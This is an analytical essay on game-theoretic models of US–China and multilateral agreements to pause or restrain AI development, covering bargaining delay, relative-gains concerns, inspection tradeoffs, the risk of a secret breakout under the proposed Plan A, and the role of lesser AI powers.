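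In Fearon's model, an agreement produces a benefit of 1 per year, of which state 1 gets z and state 2 gets 1 − z. Only two values of z are feasible. State 1 prefers the larger, x, and state 2 prefers the smaller, y. Both hold out until one gives in, and in the meantime they lose c₁ and c₂ per year. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats gets a payoff of *a* per year until the other side notices L years later, and then cooperation ends for good. Both states discount the future at a yearly rate r, which here includes the chance that the rivalry ends.

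- State 1 keeps to the agreement if rL ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]. The condition for state 2 is the same, with c₂ and 1 − z.
- If neither gives in at once, the expected time until they agree is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

A lower r means that states care more about the future, which makes the first condition easier to meet. This is the familiar result that patience helps enforcement. But a lower r also lengthens the delay, because the better agreement will bring benefits for longer and waiting another year matters less. In Fearon's example, the better agreement is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, the two sides agree within a year about 63% of the time.

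Suppose the United States and China are dividing the right to develop AI. The leader wants 70% of the benefit and the follower wants an equal split. Racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.5 a year, and cheating raises the cheater's payoff by 2 a year until the other side notices.

| Expected length of the rivalry | Longest detection lag at which either agreement would hold | Expected delay before they agree |
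|---|---|---|
| Indefinite (r = 0.05) | 7.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 more years (r = 0.15) | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| 2 more years (r = 0.55) | 8 months | 2 months |
| 1 more year (r = 1.05) | 4 months | 1 month |

Governments that expect a long rivalry have more reason to haggle over terms, but they can tolerate slow detection of cheating. If they expect AI to settle the contest within a year or two, they have less reason to haggle but need to catch cheating within months. Even a short contest could produce a long standoff if the terms determined which side ended up ahead for good, because much more would then depend on which of the two agreements they chose.

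In multilateral talks, states can threaten to go ahead without one that holds out. Fearon notes that the risk of being left out works much like a higher discount rate. France and Germany used the threat of exclusion against Britain when negotiating the Single European Act, which laid the basis for the European single market. The threat works only against states that the others can do without, and neither the United States nor China could make a two-power agreement without the other.

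Fearon's main historical example is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, thought the race was costly but believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. In 1955 he wrote that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The leader in AI would have the same reason to wait if it expected its rival to run short of chips or money, and so would the follower if it expected to catch up. When neither side knows how much the race is hurting the other, each also has a reason to hold out to show that it can sustain the race.

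But a long delay isn't inevitable. Fearon admits that allowing only two possible agreements is probably his most restrictive assumption. If states can propose any split and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree immediately. If they don't know each other's costs, the models' predictions conflict.

Linking AI to other issues could also help, because a concession on trade, for example, could make up for a smaller share of AI development. If such a concession halved the difference between the two agreements in the example, the expected delay would fall by slightly more than half. Deadlines sometimes help too. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass three times.

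Studies of past negotiations tend to find more argument about terms than fear of cheating. Fearon warns that these negotiations are a biased sample, because governments rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to enforce. They are more likely to sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Drezner (2000) found the opposite in multilateral economic sanctions, which fail because governments and companies violate them after the terms are settled. Bargaining is therefore a real obstacle, but the evidence doesn't show that it is usually a larger one than enforcement.

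### When each side minds the other's gains

The states in Fearon's model care only about their own payoffs. Rivals may also care about which of them gains more, since the one that gains more could later use its advantage against the other. Grieco (1988) argues in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that this concern can lead a state to refuse an agreement that would bring it large gains. He models the concern by subtracting the partner's lead, multiplied by a factor k, from the state's own payoff.

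Suppose two powers each get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each then subtracts a fraction ρ of its rival's payoff from its own, so mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3ρ, mutual racing is worth 1 − ρ, and racing alone is worth 5. A power that cheats gains 2 + 3ρ at once but loses 2 − 2ρ in every later round if its rival follows a trigger strategy and races from then on. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if δ ≥ (2 + 3ρ)/(4 + ρ), where δ is the weight each power gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one.

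Grieco's formula ranks the outcomes the same way when ρ = k/(1 + k), so k = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

The same concern also limits depth. In the earlier model where two equal powers choose how much to restrain themselves, subtracting ρ times the rival's payoff from each power's own reduces the deepest restraint they can sustain to b(1 − ρ) + 2δb(1 − ρ²)/(1 − δρ), as long as this is below the joint optimum of 2b. The last column of the table shows this limit when δ is 1/2, the lowest value that would allow full cooperation if neither power minded the other's gains.

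| ρ | Lowest δ that prevents cheating | Deepest restraint at δ = 1/2, as a share of the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Two powers with a ρ of 0.75 restrain themselves slightly less with an agreement than two powers with a ρ of 0 would without one. When ρ is 1, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement is possible.

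Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two competitors. In the larger group, if each state compares itself with the average of its rivals and pairs of states make separate agreements, a partner's gain raises that average only slightly. When ρ is 1, the lowest workable δ falls from 1 with two states to 0.78 with three and 0.65 with five.

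Adding states eases concerns about relative gains only if an agreement benefits just the states that make it. If restraint benefits every state, whether or not it takes part, a state that cheats gains on all the others at once, and with a ρ of 1 cooperation is impossible however many states there are. AI restraint partly benefits everyone, so having only two parties may hinder cooperation less than Snidal's result suggests.

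Other scholars have challenged the result itself. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange among Grieco, Robert Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the relative-gains problem. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, found that relative gains can keep hindering cooperation as the number of states grows, assuming that states compare percentage gains and that new states appear because an old one breaks up. In Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races*, adding a third state makes an arms race much harder to stop, though some of the states may still find it worthwhile to pause together.

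Fearon doubts that relative gains explain many failed negotiations. Grieco's evidence came from trade talks between the United States and the European Community, where governments bargained hard for advantage but showed little fear that the other side would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. Fearon adds that two states could in principle divide the gains so that the balance of power stays the same and neither has anything to fear. Relative gains would then block an agreement only if the states could not agree on such a division.

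The fear has a stronger basis in AI than in trade, because AI has direct military uses. A large enough lead could also make retaliation ineffective.

The best answer to Grieco's argument is that both powers have something to lose. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that a state will join an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Even under Grieco's formula, a state with a k of 0.7 would accept an agreement that gave it 25 and its partner 60.

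Suppose that racing by either power exposes both to an expected loss of D, as in the earlier models of shared catastrophe. In the example, if D is at least (2 + 3ρ)/(1 − ρ), neither power wants to race while the other holds back. This threshold is 2 when ρ is 0, 7 when ρ is 0.5 and 22 when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 1, a power would race however large D was, because a catastrophe would hurt its rival just as much. A shared danger therefore makes restraint attractive only to governments that care about their own safety for its own sake, and not just about their position relative to their rival.

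Some American critics of arms control consider that kind of cooperation naive. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century in which the United States hoped for agreements that were not zero-sum and repeatedly ended up at a disadvantage. But governments can sign an agreement while still seeking an advantage. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements served several purposes at once. For example, supporters of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used it to pursue both stability and advantage.

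### When inspectors see too much

Two powers that agreed on terms would still need to check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments often refuse inspections that could prove they aren't cheating, because inspectors may also learn where a state's forces are weak and how to attack them.

Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

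Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. Inspections deter it if they would catch cheating at least 40% of the time. Let m, from 0 to 1, be both the level of openness and the chance of catching a cheat. The inspecting state values the agreement at 3 and could gain vm by exploiting what it sees, where v measures how much there is to exploit. If v is 5, any m between 0.4 and 0.6 deters cheating without giving the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement. If v is 10, the inspecting state breaks the agreement once m exceeds 0.3, which is below the 0.4 needed to deter cheating.

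Setting aside the cost of monitoring, Coe and Vaynman find that the two sides could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, no matter how quickly one of them could arm in secret. Their online appendix extends the main results to the case where both sides can arm.

Their historical cases suggest that this tradeoff affects both whether rivals reach an agreement and what it covers. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch quickly to military use. Inspectors could have checked for such a switch, but Britain feared they would expose how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Spending on large warships fell, but the powers kept arming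 in other ways.

An agreement on AI could be similarly shallow. A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. But as with an aircraft factory, an outside observer can't easily tell what it is being used for. Two powers might agree to limit the construction of data centres but leave their use unrestricted.

Refusing inspections is also poor evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened, if openness had not threatened the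 regime. That is a strong claim, since the war may have had other causes, but the case does show that a complying state can have reasons to keep inspectors out.

Inspection is especially risky between two rivals, because the state that most wants to inspect is also the one best placed to exploit what it finds. When an American envoy denied that inspectors would spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop a mouse from going for the cheese. Inspectors from a third party could in principle report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust them, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

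Differences in openness also make agreement harder. American officials thought the Soviets could learn more about the United States without inspections than Americans could learn about the Soviet Union, so they pressed for inspections that the Soviets resisted. China's political system is also much more closed than the American one, so the two governments may similarly disagree about how much inspection an AI agreement needs.

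Fearon disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about how much this mattered in the Cold War. Fearon argues that American leaders in the 1950s often used verification as an excuse, because they expected to do better by continuing the race. Coe and Vaynman respond that even leaders who expect to win should prefer to get the same result without paying for a race. But both sides would have to agree on what that result would be, and Fearon thinks they fail to do so. The talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972 fit both explanations. They succeeded after satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, but the negotiators still argued at length over which missiles to count.

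Selective inspection can make the tradeoff less severe. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that it couldn't hide enough to matter. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

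In the example, a sensor that detected cheating twice as often at the same level of openness would lower the minimum m from 0.4 to 0.2. An agreement would then be possible at any m between 0.2 and 0.3, even with a v of 10.

Better equipment contributed to the 1987 treaty, but so did a change of mind among Soviet leaders. They had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that openness would do little to change the balance of power. Inspecting AI development might require a similar change of mind in both Washington and Beijing, as well as a way to confirm that a training run stays within agreed limits without revealing the model or any military work on the same computers.

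## How the fear of a secret breakout limits a two-power pause

Inspections are of little use if they uncover cheating only after the cheat is too far ahead to stop. A country attempts a breakout when it secretly resumes AI development during a pause to gain a lead before its rival can respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan examines the response window, the time in which the rival can still respond usefully. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, the longest tolerable delay stays the same if the hazard does. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks as the pause goes on, so two countries may agree to a complete halt and later find it no longer worth keeping.

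### The pause that Plan A proposes

Gan's test case is Plan A, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. The planners think they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training new models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more capable ones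 safe before resuming around 2040. Companies also have to publish their algorithms, according to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), although the planners advise against releasing the trained models.

The planners don't want the pause to last much longer, partly because they expect any treaty to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten adds that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a decade or more, and that better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller facilities train dangerous systems. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), apparently one of the planners, estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then.

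Gan's numerical example is simpler than Plan A. In it, both countries stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research, and the leader stops when its AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A's pause would last five years and start from a much higher level, so Gan's results in months don't translate directly into dates for Plan A.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

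The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The paper attributes much of China's progress to training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Progress of this kind slows as the follower runs out of things to copy.

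Gan turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability and *a* the amount the follower closes each month through its own research. Diffusion closes a further fraction k of the remaining gap each month. (This k is unrelated to the one in Grieco's formula.) Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate a + kG. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/k)e^(−kt) − a/k.

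Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/k, where u = kG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. A follower that had been keeping pace was advancing at a + kG₀, so it was G₀/(a + kG₀) months behind. Dividing T by this raw lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is always greater than 1.

If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2 and u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed, because it has only its own research left.

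The 80% figure is inferred from two rough judgments and is sensitive to them. With the same catch-up time, a raw lead of four months would imply a share of 94%, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows, gives 81%.

A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. In Gan's simulations, that would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length would reduce it only slightly more, to 27%, but a mutual pause can last longer. The chance falls to 7% with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely completes its development. If the other country also has to complete its own programme, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause.

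### How much monitoring the two would buy

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out whether both countries would keep to a pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the future is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets all the control, so surviving is worth 5 to it.

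| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and each then decides whether to comply. Monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of detecting one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that detects a breakout in time can restart its own development, which turns the breakout into a race. It would want to, because racing is worth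 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

Two conditions then determine whether the pause can hold:

- **Deterrence.** A country that cheats expects 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). This is no more than the 2.5 it gets from complying if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
- **Participation.** Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

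Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. Even when the window is longer, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so the two countries could still fail to cooperate.

Deterrence requires little detection. With a 12-month window, a monthly detection rate (m) of 0.032 is enough, even though monitoring at that level would take an average of 31 months to find a breakout. A country that cheated would have a 68% chance of succeeding. It complies only because the 32% chance of being caught makes cheating no better than cooperating.

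That would hardly reassure a government unsure how its rival weighed the risks. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require an m of about 0.19. Using Gan's figures, each country would then lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### Why the window shrinks

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that breaks out after a year can do its own research twice as fast as one that breaks out at the start.

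In the simple formula, doubling *a* halves u. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 months after a year of pause and to 5.1 months after two years. The full model gives slightly longer times. These longer times set the window in the main example because Gan assumes there that the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
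|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but paying for it would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The two countries' visible capabilities would show no change.

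| Conditions | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month at which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be secure almost to its end. After month 31.8, a follower that broke out could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. Gan estimates that matched safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. That would raise the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6, weaken the temptation to cheat, and let both countries pay for more monitoring.

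Scheduling an earlier restart would also help. At month 18.9 the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, so if the pause were due to end just under 26 months after it began, a breakout after month 18.9 could narrow the gap but not close it before the restart. If the payoffs stayed the same, the two countries could keep such a pause to the end. By Gan's estimates, they would give up little safety, since most of the reduction in risk comes in the first 24 months.

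They could also stop adding compute. With research capacity fixed, the window would stay at 12 months. Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that every tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. Davidson calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2040, an acceleration that would once have taken a year might take a day. He tentatively favours freezing hardware first and letting algorithms improve slowly, but concedes that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than inventing algorithms that humans find harder to follow.

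But compute may grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes. According to figures that Forethought quotes from the plan, the compute stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. At 1.6-fold growth, under the simple formula, cooperation would end at about month 50 instead of month 17. Cooperation would then last through most of a five-year pause if the follower were still six months behind when the pause began.

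Plan A also relies on a harsher threat than restarting. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. Many-country treaties have the same weakness when the countries meant to punish violations don't want to. Gan's punishment is more credible because a country that detects cheating in time prefers racing to waiting, but it works only while there is still time to respond.

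### When the two rivals are closer

In the main example, the follower relies mostly on diffusion, and the leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its compute. Gan also tries stronger followers that are still six months behind.

| Follower's own research capacity, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
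|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 1 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

A follower that does its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, so the pause never starts. Halving the monitoring cost would allow the pause to start, but by Gan's formula it could be sustained for only about five months.

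If the two countries are equally capable, whichever breaks out of the pause takes the lead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement is therefore possible only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Cooperation can be sustained through month 12.4 if a breakout must gain the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, but it can't be sustained at all if six months of progress is enough.

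In Gan's model, similarity in capability hurts a two-power pause because each power has less time to respond. This conflicts with the coalition model, where a pair is stable without side payments only if the smaller power has at least half the larger's weight.

The two models give more similar results for stakes. If the leader in Gan's model expects a race to give it 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. A pause would therefore be easiest to sustain between two countries with similar stakes but a clear gap in capability. Such a pair may be rare, since the more capable country will usually expect to win more, a connection that Gan's model leaves out.

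A pair could still meet both conditions. Suppose that weight in the coalition model is proportional to compute, and that the follower has half the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader. The follower then has just enough weight for the coalition to be stable, and Gan's formula allows a pause to start if the follower is at least 7.3 months behind. With equal compute, the follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind.

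Negotiations may push the two countries closer together than that. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would welcome an agreement partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. Mowshowitz reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserved American superiority. Plan A would bring the two countries much closer to equality. It makes algorithms public, and the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, according to Forethought. So the terms most likely to persuade China to join would leave both countries less time to respond to a breakout.

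### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and changing them shifts the dates considerably. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but it is 80% in Gan's simulations. At 80%, racing would be worth −0.2, and a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait. Its threat to restart would be empty, so no monitoring could deter a breakout. With the simulated risks, the pause becomes supportable only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race survivable enough to make the threat credible, and it stops being supportable at month 10.4. If the simulated chance of catastrophe in a race is instead 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that it is supportable only through month 0.1.

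The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. At the start of the main example, each country spends 0.86 of its 1.5 gain on monitoring. Plan A puts the cost of the equipment far lower. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the results at half the monitoring cost may be more realistic. But neither hardware figure includes the security risk of inspections, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

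It is also unclear whether a follower that overtakes a paused leader would gain a lasting advantage. In the main example, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader if the leader waits the full 36 months. Yet the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. The breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because the follower can use it to gain a military advantage. On the other hand, Gan assumes in the main example that the leader's own breakout always takes 12 months to become decisive. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4.

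The game covers one round of decisions at one review date, and a country that breaks out cannot stop. In practice, the temptation to forgive a breakout could weaken the threat to race in response, since returning to the pause would be worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs and racing only 1.0. Repeated reviews could make cooperation more attractive, as in models of repeated games, but they could also make the pause break down sooner. The payoff of 2.5 at month 12 is for a pause that lasts to its end, and governments that expected the pause to fail at month 19 would value it less.

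Finally, like the earlier models of two rivals, the game has no third country that could catch up while the leaders stand still.

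## The case that lesser AI powers bring the tradeoff back

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Deciding which governments are relevant is difficult. A lesser AI power is a country other than the United States and China that could build, host or supply advanced AI. If the two superpowers want to restrain their own AI development, they can either include these countries in their agreement or leave them out.

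### Leaving the others out

Suppose that in the coalition model, two superpowers, each with weight 1, form a pair, and many small countries that free ride hold the remaining weight. The more weight the small countries hold, the less the pair achieves.

| Share of total weight held by the small countries | Share of the possible gain that the pair secures | Share of that gain that goes to the small countries |
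|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 31% |
| 20% | 52% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |

If a fifth of the weight lies outside the United States and China, the two countries still secure about half of the possible gain. But they do all the extra work and keep only half of what it yields.

The coalition model has no technological leads, so it leaves out a more serious problem in AI: outsiders can keep advancing while the superpowers stand still. The catch-up formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* was meant for a follower six months behind a leader, but it applies to any outsider when the frontier has stopped moving. If the outsider was keeping pace before the halt, the time it takes to catch up is its lag multiplied by (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to its own research.

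For an outsider 18 months behind, that is about 25 months if half of its progress comes from diffusion (u = 1) and about 36 months if four fifths does (u = 4).

| Outsider's lag | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | Four fifths from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 25 months | 36 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 33 months | 48 months |
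| 36 months | 36 months | 50 months | 72 months |

The fastest outsider therefore limits how long a two-power pause can last, however far behind the rest are. Every outsider would have to start at least 30 months behind for none to catch up during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, assuming they all relied on diffusion for four fifths of their progress. If they relied on it for half, they would have to start about 43 months behind.

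Two things could make the cap tighter. First, the formula treats the outsider's own research as constant. If its research capacity instead doubled every year, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes for the follower, the outsider would close the 18-month gap in about 16 months instead of 25, or 23 instead of 36. Second, the superpowers might make copying easier by having companies publish their algorithms, as under Plan A. If that doubled the rate of diffusion, an outsider with constant research would close the gap in 20 months instead of 25, or 25 instead of 36.

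Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that companies that publish all their findings immediately have no reason to race one another, because none of them can get ahead. Gan adds that the findings would reach foreign rivals. Publication that helps the United States and China trust each other may therefore also help a third country catch up with both.

The superpowers could try to slow the outsider down. Cutting the outsider's own research by 10%, for example by restricting its supply of chips, would add about two months to the catch-up time, whether diffusion supplied four fifths of its progress or half. Cutting diffusion by 10% through better security would also add about two months if diffusion supplied four fifths, but less than one month if it supplied half.

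The superpowers could also slow down instead of stopping. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that an outsider never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the outsider could through its own research alone. If half of the outsider's progress came from diffusion, the superpowers could move at half their earlier speed indefinitely and stay ahead. If four fifths did, a fifth of their earlier speed would be enough. They would have to move faster if the outsider's research capacity grew, and at the minimum speed their lead would shrink to almost nothing.

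Staying ahead doesn't make the superpowers safe, though, because the outsider may cause a catastrophe itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leader that slows down while a follower keeps racing. The two superpowers can be treated as the leader, and an outsider six months behind as the follower.

| Share of the leader's compute that goes to capability research | Chance of a catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
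|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.85% (the least that keeps the lead) | 72% | 13% | 59% |

Slowing down helps at first, but beyond some point it only gives the follower more time to reach dangerous levels. An outsider therefore limits the depth of the superpowers' restraint as well as its duration. The simulation probably overstates the effect for a country 18 months behind, which would spend less of the period at those levels. But if the follower's programme continued after the leader finished, the chance of a catastrophe in the second row would be 83% instead of 57%.

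### Bringing the others in

The alternative is to make the lesser powers members. Without payments, the one-third condition allows a third power to join two equal superpowers only if it has as much weight as each of them. A country with a weight of 0.2 would get 0.48 as a member but 0.80 as an outsider, so it would stay out.

Payments change this, because members can then keep everyone in if their joint payoff is at least the sum of what each could get by leaving while the others stayed. In the coalition model, members with total weight W jointly get W³/2 from their own restraint, and a member of weight w that leaves gets w(W − w)² + w³/2.

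Let σ be each member's share of the total weight, w/W. (This σ is unrelated to technological uncertainty in the model by Roussel and colleagues.) Adding up the payoffs from leaving and dividing by W³ gives the condition

Σ[σ(1 − σ)² + σ³/2] ≤ 1/2.

Because the shares sum to 1, this simplifies to

2Σσ² − 1.5Σσ³ ≥ 1/2.

For a pair, the left side equals 1/2 plus half the product of the two shares, so a pair always meets the condition. With three members, the condition becomes 1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂ + 1/σ₃ ≥ 9, which holds for any three shares that sum to 1. Two equal superpowers can therefore add one smaller power of any size and still meet the condition.

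Suppose the lesser power has a weight of 0.2. It needs a payment of 0.32 to join, or 0.16 from each superpower. Each superpower then ends up with 2.26, compared with 2.04 if the two restrain themselves without it and 1.94 if one of them leaves the three-country coalition. The superpowers gain by paying because a larger coalition makes deeper restraint worthwhile for all its members.

With more than one lesser power, the condition limits their size.

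| Lesser powers added to two equal superpowers | Most that each can weigh (superpower = 1) | Most that they can hold together, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Very many | – | 14% |

The members can raise enough money to pay everyone who would gain by leaving if there are two lesser powers, each with at most about a fifth of a superpower's weight, or a large number of tiny ones that together hold at most about 14% of the total weight. Beyond these limits, the members can't raise enough.

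Suppose there are four lesser powers, each with a weight of 0.2, so that together they hold 29% of the total weight. On their own, the superpowers secure 44% of the possible gain. A coalition of all six countries would have a joint payoff of 11.0, but its members would need a total of 12.9 to be willing to stay. A coalition of the superpowers and two of the lesser powers could hold, and would secure 74% of the possible gain, but it would be fragile because its joint payoff would exceed what its members need by less than 1%.

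In this model, lesser powers bring back the tradeoff between breadth and depth when there are several of them and they hold more than about a seventh of the total weight. If they hold less, two superpowers with enough money can have both.

However, a country's weight in the model is a poor measure of the danger it poses in AI. The model assumes that a country with little weight does little harm by staying out. But a small state that built a dangerous system could cause as large a catastrophe as a superpower could. The superpowers might then need its restraint as much as each other's, and it could demand a payment close to everything they stood to gain from an agreement. The thresholds in the table would be far too optimistic, because they assume that a small country would join for a small payment.

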